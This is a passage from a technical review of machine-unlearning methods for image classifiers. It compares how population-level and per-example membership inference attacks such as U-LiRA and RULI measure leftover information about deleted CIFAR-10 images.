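Minimising all the terms at once made the loss oscillate, so Kurmanji and colleagues alternate between a pass over the forget set to increase the divergence and a pass over the retain set to restore accuracy. They add extra retain passes at the end if needed. Forget passes alone ruined accuracy on the retained and held-out images, and when there were too few forget passes, the error on the forget set fell again.

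The last term rewards any departure from the original network, however large, and the objective never refers to the retrained model. A retrained network still labels many of the deleted photographs correctly, so SCRUB can easily change the network's outputs on them too much. To correct this, the developer uses *rewinding*, which means saving the network after every epoch and, once training ends, returning to the saved version whose forget-set error is closest to the final network's error on similar held-out images.

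### What the attacker learns from

Population-level tests differ mainly in the outputs used to train the attacker. Hayes et al. report that Graves et al. and Ma et al. used the original shadow-model attack unchanged. Both groups split the training data in half, trained the model on one half and then unlearned the forget set, and trained shadow models on the other half. The attacker learns to distinguish the shadow models' outputs on their training examples from their outputs on other examples, then applies the same test to the unlearned model's outputs.

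No shadow model in this design goes through unlearning, so the attack is never trained on unlearned outputs, and it misclassifies an over-unlearned photograph as one that was never in the model's training data.

Neither Golatkar and colleagues nor Jia and colleagues used shadow models. Both groups instead trained the attacker on the unlearned network's outputs, with retained photographs as members and test photographs as non-members. This avoids a mismatch between the shadow models and the model under test, but the attacker still doesn't learn what the network's outputs on unlearned photographs look like. Golatkar and colleagues partly made up for this by running the same test on a retrained model and comparing the results. The comparison shows whether the attacker labels far more photographs as non-members after unlearning than after retraining, but it gives only the total.

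Hayes and colleagues describe these attackers as using *entropy*, which measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes. Entropy takes no account of the correct answer. A network that calls a dog a horse with 99% confidence can give the same entropy as one that calls it a dog with 99% confidence, so this attacker may mistake a badly over-unlearned photograph for one the network still remembers. (Jia and colleagues describe their own attacker as based on confidence.)

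In the tests by Kurmanji and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues, the attacker learns from the unlearned model's outputs. The evaluator gives it part of the forget set and an equal number of test photographs, each labelled by set, and scores it on photographs held back from both sets. Goel and colleagues use the model's confidence in the correct class and choose the cutoff that best separates the labelled photographs. Kurmanji and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the loss. The two tests are similar because a logistic regression with only one input also amounts to a single cutoff.

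This attacker learns from the data which side of the cutoff to flag, so it can detect a forget set that is over-unlearned as a whole. It does badly in the mixed case from the worked example, where unlearning leaves the losses of some photographs too low and those of others too high.

Goel and colleagues raised a different objection, that membership tests check only whether a model has memorised the deleted examples. Bad training data can also change how a model treats new images. To test for this, they swapped the labels of some training images between two classes, used each method to unlearn those images, and checked whether the model still confused the two classes. They found that unlearning only the last layer removed a small fraction of the information about the deleted images.

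Kurmanji and colleagues ran a version of this test with a ResNet on a small five-class subset of CIFAR-10, swapping the labels of 50 images in each direction between two classes. Out of 200 test images from those classes, the original model mistook 92 for the other class, and the retrained model mistook 18.3 on average. Fine-tuning left 79.3 mistakes, EU-k left 63.3, and SCRUB left 19.7. This was evidence in SCRUB's favour that didn't depend on a membership attack, but it concerned the model's behaviour on new images and didn't show whether someone could identify the deleted ones.

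### SCRUB under the basic attack

For their main privacy test, Kurmanji and colleagues used the logistic regression on losses, which they call the basic attack. They pretrained each network on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, and then trained it on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation. In *selective forgetting*, the forget set was 100 images from one class. In *class forgetting*, it was every training image of that class. The comparison images came from the same class in the test set, so that the attacker could not score well just by distinguishing classes. They fitted the attacker on four fifths of the losses and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeated this until each fifth had been used for testing, and averaged the accuracy. They ran every experiment with three random seeds.

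These are the results for a ResNet-18, a standard image network. Forget error is the share of deleted photographs that the model labels wrongly.

| Model | Selective: forget error | Selective: attack accuracy | Class: forget error | Class: attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 29.33% | 54.00% | 100% | 49.33% |
| Original | 0% | 65.33% | 0% | 71.10% |
| Fine-tuning | 0% | 64.00% | 0.33% | 75.57% |
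| NegGrad+ | 45.33% | 66.67% | 61.00% | 69.57% |
| CF-k | 0% | 65.00% | 0.04% | 75.73% |
| EU-k | 13.67% | 53.00% | 97.48% | 54.20% |
| SCRUB | 71.67% | 78.00% | 100% | 52.20% |
| SCRUB with rewinding | 19.33% | 58.67% | 100% | 52.20% |

The basic attack was weak, but it still showed that fine-tuning and CF-k had done almost nothing and that SCRUB had over-unlearned. In selective forgetting, SCRUB without rewinding mislabelled 71.67% of the deleted photographs, while the retrained model mislabelled 29.33%. The attack picked out SCRUB's deleted photographs 78% of the time, compared with 65.33% when no unlearning had been done.

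Rewinding lowered this to 58.67%, compared with 54.00% for the retrained model, but the test was too small to tell the two apart with confidence. With three runs of 100 deleted and 100 test photographs each, sampling alone gives each average a standard error of about two points, so the 4.67-point gap is only about one and a half times its standard error. The rewound models' forget error also varied widely across the three seeds, with a mean of 19.33%, ten points below the retrained model's, and a standard deviation of 14.64 points. So rewinding seems to have replaced too much unlearning with, on average, somewhat too little.

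In class forgetting, SCRUB passed easily, at 52.20%, and rewinding made no difference. A model retrained without a class mislabels every image of that class, in both the forget set and the test set. SCRUB can therefore maximise the error on the forget set without exceeding the retrained model's error. In selective forgetting, the rest of the class stays in the retain set, so the target error is much lower. Kurmanji and colleagues point out that this makes rewinding more useful when the forget set is a smaller part of its class.

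The amount of over-unlearning also depended on the network. On All-CNN, a smaller convolutional design, the appendix gives SCRUB an attack accuracy of 51.00% in selective forgetting without rewinding, compared with 51.33% for retraining. (The main text prints 54.30% for this case, which is the appendix's figure for class forgetting.)

Some of the other passes are very weak evidence of forgetting. Kurmanji and colleagues repeated the tests on Lacuna-10, a dataset of photographs of ten celebrities. In class forgetting with a ResNet, the attack was 56.00% accurate on the original model and 55.00% on the retrained one. It couldn't distinguish a model with no unlearning from a perfectly unlearned one, so a good score was no evidence for any method. In another experiment, they tested unlearning of ten CIFAR-100 images in a network with about 138 million parameters. The attack's accuracy on the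 retrained model averaged 45.00% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 19.04 points.

SCRUB was attractive because it appeared to forget quickly and with little loss of accuracy. In selective forgetting on the ResNet, it ran 7.4 times faster than retraining, and its test error with rewinding was 17.54%, compared with 17.38% for the retrained model. EU-k did slightly better than rewound SCRUB against the basic attack in that setting, but it was only 1.26 times faster than retraining.

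### The score for sparse unlearning

Jia and colleagues reported a different score, MIA-Efficacy. An attacker trained to separate retained from test photographs labels the forget set, and the score is the percentage it labels as non-members. They write that a higher score implies the model holds less information about the forget set, but also that a method should aim to match the retrained model's score, not simply score high. The second reading is the sound one, and it at least penalises over-unlearning of the set as a whole.

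The main test of sparse unlearning was to remove the influence of a random 10% of CIFAR-10's training images from a ResNet-18. Three versions of the method differed in how the sparsity penalty changed during training.

| Model | MIA-Efficacy | Gap to retraining | Test accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 13.12 | – | 94.42% | 42.15 |
| Sparse, constant penalty | 14.64 | 1.52 | 87.30% | 2.53 |
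| Sparse, growing penalty | 8.75 | 4.37 | 90.63% | 2.53 |
| Sparse, shrinking penalty | 12.71 | 0.41 | 91.26% | 2.53 |

The version with the shrinking penalty came within 0.41 points of retraining in about a sixteenth of the time, though it lost about three points of test accuracy. It was also the best of three versions, chosen on this same comparison, so the true gap is probably a little larger.

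A much bigger problem is that the attacker could barely tell training data from unseen data, as the retrained model's own score shows. That model never trained on any of the deleted photographs, so a perfect attacker would label all of them non-members and the score would be 100. The actual attacker labelled only 13.12% of them non-members and took the other 87% for training data. Sparse unlearning's score of 12.71 therefore only matches the rate at which a poor attacker happens to be right.

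Similar totals can also hide differences between photographs. Out of every 1,000 deleted images, the attacker labels about 131 as non-members on the retrained model and about 127 on the sparse model, but these may be largely different images. Some photographs could still show clear traces of training while over-unlearning makes others stand out, and the count would barely change.

In the same setting, plain fine-tuning scored 14.97 on MIA-Efficacy, only 1.85 points from retraining, although Kurmanji and colleagues found fine-tuned models about as easy to attack as the original model. The two groups ran fine-tuning differently. Jia and colleagues' version changed the network enough to lower accuracy on the retained images to 96.61%, while Kurmanji and colleagues' network still labelled every retained and deleted image correctly in selective forgetting. The results therefore don't directly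 contradict each other, but a method could nearly match retraining on MIA-Efficacy without very thorough unlearning.

Jia and colleagues also tried setting 95% of the weights to zero before unlearning. Over ten trials, this reduced the gap for fine-tuning from 1.85 to 0.81 points. For influence unlearning, which estimates how the weights would have changed without the deleted data, the gap fell from 8.05 to 2.24. Sparsity narrowed the gap for every method they tested. These results support their claim about sparse versus dense networks more strongly than any claim that the deleted images were safe.

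### The first per-example test of unlearning

Kurmanji and colleagues wrote that the membership attacks in earlier unlearning papers were simple and far from the state of the art in privacy research, and they described their own basic attack as close to the usual kind. They therefore included an adaptation of LiRA to unlearning in their appendix, the first to their knowledge. It made the same substitution as the later U-LiRA.

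Kurmanji and colleagues tested selective forgetting on CIFAR-10, deleting 200 images from one class. They trained 256 shadow models on random halves of the training data and applied each unlearning method to them with many different forget sets. The appendix gives 10,000 forget sets for each shadow model, which taken literally means 2.56 million unlearning runs per method, whereas Hayes and colleagues later used about 10,000 runs in total. For every image in the class, the attacker then had 256 models that had unlearned it and 256 that had never seen it. Kurmanji and colleagues attacked five target models per method, each with its own seed and forget set.

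Rewinding at this scale would have been awkward, so the researchers instead kept only the SCRUB runs whose final forget error was within 0.1 of the error on held-out images of the same class.

SCRUB resisted the attack best, both in AUC and at the low false-positive rates that matter most for privacy. NegGrad+ also did well, but CF-k usually gave no more privacy than the original model. Kurmanji and colleagues cautioned that their original models were unusually easy to attack because they were trained without data augmentation and so overfitted more than a modern CIFAR-10 classifier would.

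EU-k did much worse on this test than on the basic attack. In selective forgetting on the ResNet, the basic attack had correctly classified only 53.00% of EU-k's deleted images, slightly fewer than for the retrained model. Under the LiRA adaptation, EU-k only sometimes improved on the original model's privacy, and then only slightly. The experiments differed in the number of deleted images and the amount of training data, so the attack may not explain all of the change. Still, within the same paper, EU-k looked as good as retraining under a shared rule and poor under a per-example one. Two of the paper's four authors, Jamie Hayes and Eleni Triantafillou, later made that comparison systematically in the 2024 re-test.

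## What per-example attacks found on the same image classifiers

Hayes and colleagues ran a population-level attack and a per-example attack, U-LiRA, on the same unlearned classifiers, so any difference in their scores had to come from the attacks. Both attacks showed that unlearning had some effect. Against the two best methods, SCRUB and ℓ1-sparse unlearning, the population-level attack did only slightly better than guessing, but U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large.

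### How the experiment worked

Hayes and colleagues trained their 256 ResNet-18 networks for more than 80 epochs on 25,000 images each. They used 40 forget sets per network, which gave them 10,240 unlearned networks for each method. They tested seven methods: fine-tuning, NegGrad, NegGrad+, CF-k, EU-k, ℓ1-sparse unlearning and SCRUB. They first tuned each method's learning rate, number of epochs and other settings.

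Every forget set held 200 of the roughly 2,500 dog images (class 5) that each network had trained on. Hayes and colleagues took this setting from Kurmanji and colleagues because it had been the hardest for membership attacks, so the choice favoured the unlearning methods.

The never-seen dogs also came from CIFAR-10's training set, in the half that the network hadn't used. The dogs each network trained on were chosen at random, so neither attack could succeed by exploiting a systematic difference between the deleted pictures and the unseen ones.

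The researchers discarded failed runs, keeping a SCRUB run only if the network was still accurate on the retained images, less accurate on the deleted dog images, and about as accurate on those as on held-out dog images. A developer can check these three conditions without retraining, so the results describe networks that a careful developer would have accepted.

If no runs had failed, each dog image would have been in the forget sets of about 205 of the 5,120 shadow models. The researchers used 128 shadow models per image because, after discarding failed runs, that was the most they had for all 5,000 images. A network that had trained on a particular image unlearned it about three times on average, so some of the 128 shadow models for an image probably share a starting network. This would make the fitted curves a little noisier than if all 128 were independent.

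Hayes and colleagues implemented the population-level attacks from the unlearning literature and used the one that performed best, the logistic regression of Kurmanji and colleagues. For each target network, they trained it on the network's outputs for 100 deleted and 100 never-seen dog images, then scored it on another 100 of each. Training on the target's own outputs gave it an advantage over U-LiRA, which learned only from other networks. Sampling error could explain a gap of several points in the earlier tests, which used three seeds, but not here, because both scores are averages over 5,120 target networks.

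### How much information remained

Before unlearning, both attacks scored similarly and were right more than 78% of the time. This is probably because the networks had memorised their training images and gave nearly all of them very high confidence, so the same high threshold can be used for every dog. The mistakes would mostly be easy dogs that a network labels with near certainty whether or not it was trained on them, and a per-example rule can't separate those either. Unlearning lowers the confidence on each deleted dog towards the level given by networks that were never trained on it. A single threshold then works less well because that level differs from dog to dog.

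Against SCRUB and ℓ1-sparse unlearning, the population-level attack's accuracy fell below 55%, reducing its advantage over random guessing from about 28 points to less than 5. U-LiRA's advantage was two to three times as large, or at most about 15 points (65% accuracy). The two methods had therefore removed roughly half to two thirds of the attacker's advantage when measured by U-LiRA, compared with more than four fifths when measured by the population-level attack.

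The re-test therefore overturned the conclusion that little information about the deleted images remained, although SCRUB and ℓ1-sparse unlearning still made the attacker's task harder. Hayes and colleagues conclude that leakage stays high after unlearning, which is strong wording for an average attack accuracy of at most about 65%. They report accuracy and predicted probabilities but not detection at a 1% false-positive rate, so the average doesn't show how many deleted dog images an attacker could identify with confidence.

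Another experiment shows how much a shared rule's answers depend on the photograph. In *Deep Unlearn*, Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) retrained CIFAR-100 classifiers without the forget set from ten random starting points. They used a logistic regression attack on each classifier's losses and counted how often it labelled each forget-set image as forgotten. None of the classifiers had trained on those images. If the attack's answers were coin flips, it would label about one image in a thousand as forgotten all ten times. For the ResNet-18 classifiers, it did so for 10% of the images. These answers were correct by the attack's own scoring, but they can't have come from any trace of training, so the attack was responding to something about the images themselves, such as how hard they are to classify.

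### Whether a cheap test can still rank the methods

The two attacks gave different estimates of how much information remained, but similar rankings of the unlearning methods. Hayes and colleagues infer that an attack that needs less compute may be enough to decide which of two methods unlearns better. This matters in practice because U-LiRA needed 10,240 unlearning runs for every method, while the logistic regression can run on a single unlearned network.

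A later paper, *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025), proposes add-ons for existing unlearning methods and cites the similar order as a reason to measure the add-ons' effect with simple attacks that need little compute. It only needs to compare each method with and without the add-on.

Cadet and colleagues provide some independent support. They first used a population-level attack to compare 18 methods on five image datasets and two kinds of network. Two methods tied for first place. One transposes the weights in the convolutional layers, the other resets selected weights, and both then train on the retain set. They then ran U-LiRA on the best performers, using 640 models trained on CIFAR-10 images, and both methods resisted it. They had also considered plain fine-tuning a strong candidate after the first test, but they don't list it among the methods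 that resisted U-LiRA. Because they ran U-LiRA only on the best performers, they could have missed a good method that the population-level attack had wrongly rejected.

EU-k is a possible counterexample. In Kurmanji and colleagues' tests, it did slightly better than rewound SCRUB against the basic attack but clearly worse against the adaptation of LiRA.

A shared threshold can rank unlearning methods in the wrong order when they make different kinds of error. In the earlier worked example, a method that left every score 2 too high gave 58% attack accuracy with a shared threshold and 84% with per-example thresholds. Suppose a second method leaves half of the scores 3 too high and the other half 3 too low. The best shared threshold is then right about 52% of the time, while per-example thresholds are right 93% of the time. The second method would rank higher under the shared threshold, even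 though it is worse.

Hayes and colleagues observed the similar order among at most seven methods in one set-up. This supports using a simple attack to rule out methods that barely work, such as CF-k. It is weaker support for using one to choose between two good methods, especially if one method unlearns more unevenly than the other. An add-on could make a method unlearn more unevenly, so an improvement measured by a simple attack might not hold for every deleted image.

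### Dogs that became easier to identify

An average accuracy of 60% could mean that every deleted dog image is slightly exposed or that a few are badly exposed, so Hayes and colleagues examined all 5,000 dog images separately. For each image, they took 100 target networks that had it in the forget set. They used U-LiRA to compute the probability that each network had trained on the image, before and after unlearning, and averaged the change over the 100 networks. With perfect unlearning, the probability afterwards would be one half.

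CF-k changed little for most dog images, though Hayes and colleagues stress that this holds for the number of layers they chose to fine-tune. The other methods lowered the probability for a large share of the images, and SCRUB and ℓ1-sparse unlearning seemed to lower it for the most images. But every method also made some images easier to identify than before unlearning.

For example, suppose networks give an easy picture of a dog a rescaled confidence of about 8 whether or not they trained on it. An attacker can't tell whether the picture was in the training data, so U-LiRA puts the probability at about one half. If unlearning then pushes the score down to 5, the attacker can tell that the picture was in the training data, because networks that never saw it almost never score it so low.

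Some of the measured increases are probably noise. Each average covers only 100 networks, so a dog whose risk hadn't changed would show a small increase about half the time. Large increases are better evidence of harm than the number of dogs with any increase.

The researchers repeated part of the experiment with cars and with trucks in place of dogs, using only SCRUB. SCRUB lowered the overall risk for both classes, but some images in each still had a predicted probability far above one half.

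Hayes and colleagues question whether success should be measured by the number of images that improve. If a method protects most people but consistently exposes a few, the average doesn't show that those few would have been better off not requesting deletion.

### The images that nobody asked to delete

Hayes and colleagues made the same before-and-after comparison for dog images in the retain set, and found that SCRUB, NegGrad+, CF-k and ℓ1-sparse unlearning all made a substantial fraction of them easier to identify. NegGrad+ was the worst, increasing the exposure of nearly 70% of them. Researchers studying approximate unlearning usually ignore the privacy of retained images because they assume a worried owner could have asked for deletion, but Hayes and colleagues consider this too simple.

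A plausible explanation for this finding is that the network has more opportunity to memorise the retain set, since all four methods train further on it. Hayes and colleagues suggest doing this further training with differential privacy to limit the effect. They also compare their finding to the "privacy onion effect", an earlier observation that protecting some training examples can expose others.

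The 70% is the share of retained dog images that became easier to identify, and many may have become only slightly so. The comparison also covered only class 5, the dogs, whose retained images resemble the deleted ones most closely, so the results may differ for retained images of ships or horses.

*Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) studies an attacker who can query the model both before and after unlearning. It finds that a measure combining the two models' confidence identifies retained training data better than either model's confidence alone. Hayes and colleagues gave their attacker only the unlearned model, so their figures may understate the exposure of retained images when people can query a service both before and after unlearning.

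In practice, an attacker may not know whether an image was retained, deleted or never used. The main experiment left out the possibility that it was retained. In a further test, Hayes and colleagues built a shadow distribution for each of the three cases for every dog image, then assigned the image to the case that made its observed score most likely. They counted mistaking a deleted image for a retained one as an error, even though both had been in the training data.

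Adding a third option didn't lower the attack's accuracy, even though random guessing among three groups is right only a third of the time. The attack easily recognised retained dogs, and most of its errors were between deleted and never-seen dogs. The researchers plotted the scores of one dog to show why. Before unlearning, the deleted and retained distributions were identical and barely overlapped with the never-seen one. SCRUB moved the deleted distribution until it overlapped with the never-seen one, and left the retained distribution well apart from both.

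This also means that a deleted dog picture is unlikely to pass for a retained one, so an attacker who misclassifies it will usually take it for a picture the network never saw. Providers want this confusion, but it is incomplete. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) makes separating retained, deleted and unseen examples its main task, using a population-level attack. It describes U-LiRA as covering only deleted and unseen examples, which is true of the main version but not of this extension.

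### Why the same run hides one dog and exposes another

Part of the variation is due to chance. Hayes and colleagues trained 100 target networks that unlearned one dog image with SCRUB and 100 that never saw it, changing only the order of the training batches within each group. The shadow distributions for this image were well separated, so it should have been easy to identify. Across the networks that had unlearned it, U-LiRA's average probability that the image had been unlearned was above 0.9. But the probability was below 0.6 for 20 of these 100 networks, and for ten of them U-LiRA wrongly classified the image as never seen.

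Whether a deletion worked for this dog therefore depended partly on the order of the batches. Averaged across networks, the probability was above one half for most of the 5,000 dogs, so U-LiRA usually recognised them as deleted. For many dogs, the probability also varied widely between networks. A developer who checks a single unlearned network can't tell how well the same method will protect the same image next time.

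Hayes and colleagues list this randomness among the reasons why approximate unlearning fails against U-LiRA, since an image can be identifiable because its score landed in the tail of a distribution. But randomness alone can't give an attacker an advantage, which requires the unlearned and never-seen distributions to differ. If they were identical, a score in the tail would be equally likely under both, and the attacker would learn nothing from it. More noise usually makes two distributions overlap more. Batch order explains only why the attack's success varies between runs.

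Their second explanation, that a network unlearns different images at different rates, accounts for that difference. SCRUB's stopping rule uses only the overall accuracy on the forget set, so dog images that the network still remembers too well can offset those on which unlearning has gone too far. U-LiRA avoids this by comparing the network's output on each image with the outputs of networks that never trained on that image.

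The stopping rule also has to balance forgetting against accuracy on the retained images, because unlearning too aggressively damages that accuracy. An attacker has no such trade-off and can use any remaining mismatch.

An obvious remedy is to choose a separate stopping point for each example. Hayes and colleagues tried this when unlearning random strings from a language model, and dropped each string from further training whenever its loss rose above its average in models that had never seen it. U-LiRA was still more than 75% accurate. The losses of many dropped strings kept rising, probably because the network was learning to give a high loss to random strings in general. Examples share the same weights, so unlearning one can change the loss on others that have already been dropped. This was one attempt on unusually uniform text, and a better procedure may exist for photographs. But it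 suggests that a developer would have to control how unlearning one example affects the rest, which is harder than choosing 200 stopping points.

### How far the result reaches

The main experiment used one dataset of very small photographs, one modest-sized network design and, for most results, one class. The networks overfitted because they trained on half of the usual data without augmentation. With 73% test accuracy, they probably leaked more than better-trained classifiers would.

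The researchers also picked the forget sets that were hardest to attack, tuned each method and removed its failed runs, all of which favoured the unlearning methods. The figures are specific to this set-up, but the gap between the two attacks wasn't caused by a weakened baseline or badly run unlearning.

Rankings of individual methods may transfer less well. SCRUB was one of the two best methods in Hayes and colleagues' comparison, but eleven of the 18 methods in Cadet and colleagues' population-level ranking placed above it. Cadet and colleagues trained with augmentation and deleted a random 10% of the training images across all classes. Seven of their methods were top entries in a 2023 unlearning competition, and Hayes and colleagues didn't test these entries. Two of them succeeded against U-LiRA, so the 2024 results apply to the seven methods that Hayes and colleagues tested and don't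 show that approximate unlearning is weak in general.

Other researchers have adopted this set-up. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) again trains ResNet-18 networks on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, divides the networks into 128 shadow and 128 target networks, and draws its examples from a fixed pool of 1,000 dog images. Keeping the design constant makes new methods easier to compare with old ones, but it adds no evidence about other kinds of data. Some tests called U-LiRA use a different scale. For example, *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports U-LiRA scores from only three shadow networks.

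## Later experiments that tested the per-example test itself

U-LiRA is only one attack, so a low score may also mean that the attack was weak. Naderloui and colleagues argue that U-LiRA compares unlearned models with the wrong reference and tests the wrong images by choosing photographs at random. Their replacement, RULI (Rectified Unlearning Evaluation Framework via Likelihood Inference), found much more leakage on a small group of strongly memorised images. But when they ran their own version of U-LiRA on ordinary images, it did little better than guessing, which conflicts with the results of Hayes and colleagues.

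### The right reference for an unseen photograph

In Hayes and colleagues' description, U-LiRA compares models that trained on a photograph and then unlearned it with models that trained from scratch without it. The attacker, however, always queries a model that has gone through unlearning. Even if the photograph was never in the training data, the provider has unlearned other photographs, which may have changed the model's output on this one.

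Naderloui and colleagues therefore add a *held-out* distribution of a photograph's scores in models that never trained on it but unlearned other examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a photograph scores around 5 in retrained models, around 3 in these held-out models, and around 4 in models that trained on it and then unlearned it, each with a standard deviation of 1. U-LiRA as written would flag any score below 4.5. It would flag 69% of the unlearned cases but also 93% of the held-out ones, so it would be right only 38% of the time. With the held-out distribution as the reference, the attack would flag any score above 3.5 and be right 69% of the time.

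The wrong reference can also exaggerate leakage. Suppose the photograph scores around 3 in both unlearned and held-out models, and around 5 in retrained ones. An evaluator who tests the attack on outputs from unlearned and retrained models will measure 84% accuracy, but only because the photograph's scores differ between those two groups. Someone who has only the unlearned model can't tell whether the photograph was deleted or never used.

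Naderloui and colleagues checked whether the two references differ by plotting the scores of 12 random dog images from CIFAR-10 after ℓ1-sparse unlearning, NegGrad+ and GA+, which raises the loss on the forget set and then fine-tunes on the retain set. For all three methods, the held-out scores differed clearly from the retrained scores on every image. When the researchers retrained the networks instead of unlearning, the two sets of scores looked alike.

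The objection is correct for the written procedure, but it largely does not apply to the image experiments that Hayes and colleagues ran. Their shadow models that were never trained on the target photograph had unlearned other photographs, so the experiments already used a held-out distribution. The error could still affect anyone who implements U-LiRA from the published algorithm, as Naderloui and colleagues did.

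### How RULI produces two scores

For CIFAR-10, Naderloui and colleagues trained 90 ResNet-18 shadow networks for 50 epochs each. Each target image had three roles: a third of the networks trained on it and kept it, a third trained on it and then unlearned it, and a third never saw it. This gave 30 scores per image for each role after unlearning. The researchers also recorded each network's scores before unlearning, and used the scores for images it had never seen to form the retrained distribution. They fitted every distribution with a kernel density estimate.

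Let $o$ be the unlearned model's score on image $z$. The leakage score is

$$\Lambda(z) = \frac{p(o \mid \text{trained on } z\text{, then unlearned it})}{p(o \mid \text{never saw } z\text{, unlearned other examples})}.$$

The second score is for the matching game, in which the attacker must tell unlearned outputs from retrained ones. Its numerator is the same, but its denominator is the probability under models trained without $z$ that have not unlearned anything. No outsider would receive outputs from both kinds of model, so Naderloui and colleagues present this score as a check for developers, not as an attack.

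Thirty scores are enough for a rough curve but give little information about the tails, which determine how many images an attack can identify at a 1% false-positive rate. In return, RULI needs less computation. For 1,200 target images, Naderloui and colleagues estimate that it takes 36 times as much computation as training one shadow network, compared with about 270 times for U-LiRA. The figure of 36 seems to be based on 30 networks, each needing 1.2 times the normal computation, but their main experiments trained 90, so the real saving is probably smaller.

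### Which deleted images to attack

Most training images are hard to identify as training data even before unlearning. Naderloui and colleagues ran ordinary LiRA on CIFAR-10 with 256 shadow networks and sorted 25,000 training images by how easily it identified them. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, LiRA identified 627 of them (2.5%), which they called *vulnerable*. They drew their *protected* images from the 16,586 for which LiRA estimated a membership probability within 0.001 of one half.

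They then attacked four unlearning methods using different forget sets. Each cell in the table gives RULI's attack accuracy, followed by its true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate. In the last column, the forget set mixes vulnerable and protected images, and the attack targets only the vulnerable ones.

| Method | Random images | One class | Vulnerable only | Vulnerable, mixed with protected |
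|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1-sparse | 48%; 1% | 53.75%; 0% | 50.5%; 1% | 53.37%; 1.9% |
| SCRUB | 51.75%; 3% | 57%; 1% | 54.5%; 5% | 68.27%; 8.53% |
| GA+ | 54.75%; 7% | 55.25%; 3% | 65%; 6% | 68.5%; 22.75% |
| NegGrad+ | 52.75%; 4% | 58.5%; 4% | 70.25%; 21% | 72.36%; 18.48% |

These figures come from a single run of training and unlearning. If the 600 random targets were divided equally among the three roles, the attack was tested on 200 deleted and 200 never-seen images. Its accuracy would then have a standard error of about 2.5 points, and a false-positive rate of 1% would allow only two false positives. Most differences in the first column could therefore be due to chance. The rise for SCRUB from 51.75% to 68.27% is too large to be chance, and when the researchers repeated the mixed setting ten times, accuracy still averaged 65.5%, with a TPR of 11.8%.

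On the protected images in the same mixed forget set, the attack on SCRUB was right 49.98% of the time, no better than guessing. The same unlearning run left the vulnerable images exposed. An average over a random forget set would barely show this difference, because only about five of 200 random images would be vulnerable.

SCRUB left vulnerable images more exposed when it deleted them together with protected images than when it deleted them alone. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that this comes from averaging gradients over a mini-batch, because protected images need almost no change and so dilute the larger update that strongly memorised images need. To test this, they sorted the forget set by memorisation, so that each mini-batch contained images memorised to a similar degree. The attack's accuracy on SCRUB fell to 61% and its TPR to 3%, which supports their explanation. To use this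 sorting in practice, a provider would first have to estimate how strongly the model had memorised each image, which usually means training many models. NegGrad+ doesn't fit the pattern as well, since the attack's TPR was slightly higher when the forget set contained only vulnerable images.

In a related experiment, more than half of the images in the forget set were vulnerable, unlike in a typical deletion request. Naderloui and colleagues reduced the share to 5% and adjusted SCRUB's settings accordingly. The attack was still 68.5% accurate on the vulnerable images, with a TPR of 8.7%, so the result doesn't depend on an unusually high share of them.

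An attack that targets only vulnerable images still needs a separate rule for each image. The researchers trained a shared-rule attack on the shadow networks' outputs for vulnerable images only. Across the four methods on CIFAR-10, RULI's true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate was on average 11.88 times that of the shared-rule attack. They found a similar gap on TinyImageNet, another collection of small photographs, using a pretrained vision transformer. They fine-tuned it for only two epochs, and it reached at least 84% test accuracy. After SCRUB, RULI identified 10.9% of the vulnerable images, compared with 1.0% for the shared rule. This result makes it harder to attribute the whole gap to the badly overfitted networks of earlier experiments.

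Selecting targets by vulnerability could bias the test if the deleted and never-seen groups contained different kinds of image. Naderloui and colleagues checked this with a classifier that used only the images, not the model under attack. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 52.0%, compared with 51.3% for randomly selected groups, so differences between the images helped the attack very little.

The list of vulnerable images is less reliable. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* found that the set of examples LiRA flags at extremely low false-positive rates changes considerably from run to run, though the overall ranking of examples stays informative. Another run would probably replace some of the 627 images. Any images listed by chance would be safer than the rest, so including them should make RULI understate how exposed the most vulnerable images are.

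### Two versions of U-LiRA that disagree

Naderloui and colleagues also ran U-LiRA, using their own code, on random images from one class, as Hayes and colleagues had. Over ten runs, its accuracy averaged 53.75% against SCRUB and 50.2% against ℓ1-sparse unlearning, compared with as much as about 65% against these methods in the original experiments. If the new figures applied to the original networks, both methods would have passed.

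| | Hayes and colleagues | Naderloui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy of the networks | 73% | about 91% when retrained |
| Training | more than 80 epochs | 50 epochs |
| Scores behind each fitted curve | 128 | 30 |
| Reference for unseen images | models that unlearned other images | retrained models |
| Tuning of unlearning | failed runs discarded, using held-out dogs | grid search to match retrained accuracy |
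| Targets | dogs | random images from one class |

When Naderloui and colleagues replaced U-LiRA with RULI on the same one-class targets, accuracy was 53.32% against SCRUB and 51.73% against ℓ1-sparse unlearning. The held-out reference distribution therefore made almost no difference in this setting.

A serious bug in Naderloui and colleagues' version of U-LiRA is also unlikely. On the vulnerable images in a mixed forget set, their U-LiRA code reached 62.8% accuracy against SCRUB and 55.7% against ℓ1-sparse unlearning. RULI did better against SCRUB, at 65.5%, and slightly worse against ℓ1-sparse, at 54.4%. Most of the extra leakage they found therefore came from choosing vulnerable targets rather than from RULI's new design.

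Using 30 scores per curve instead of 128 makes the fit noisier and should weaken the attack somewhat. But the attack still worked on vulnerable images with 30 scores, so this can't be the main reason either.

The overlap between the shadow models' training sets may also make the original figure a little too high. At most, if all the variation comes from the choice of training data, Jälkö and colleagues' proposed correction would reduce an accuracy of 65% to about 61%. That would explain only part of the gap between the two experiments, and possibly none of it, since both drew their networks' training data from CIFAR-10.

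The most likely explanation is that the networks differed in how much they had memorised. Before any unlearning, attacks on the networks of Hayes and colleagues were right more than 78% of the time. Naderloui and colleagues' sorting of their training images suggests a much lower initial accuracy. LiRA did no better than chance on about two thirds of those images, so its overall accuracy would have been about 67% even if it had been right about all the rest. A random selection from one class therefore contained mostly images that LiRA could not identify as training data even before unlearning.

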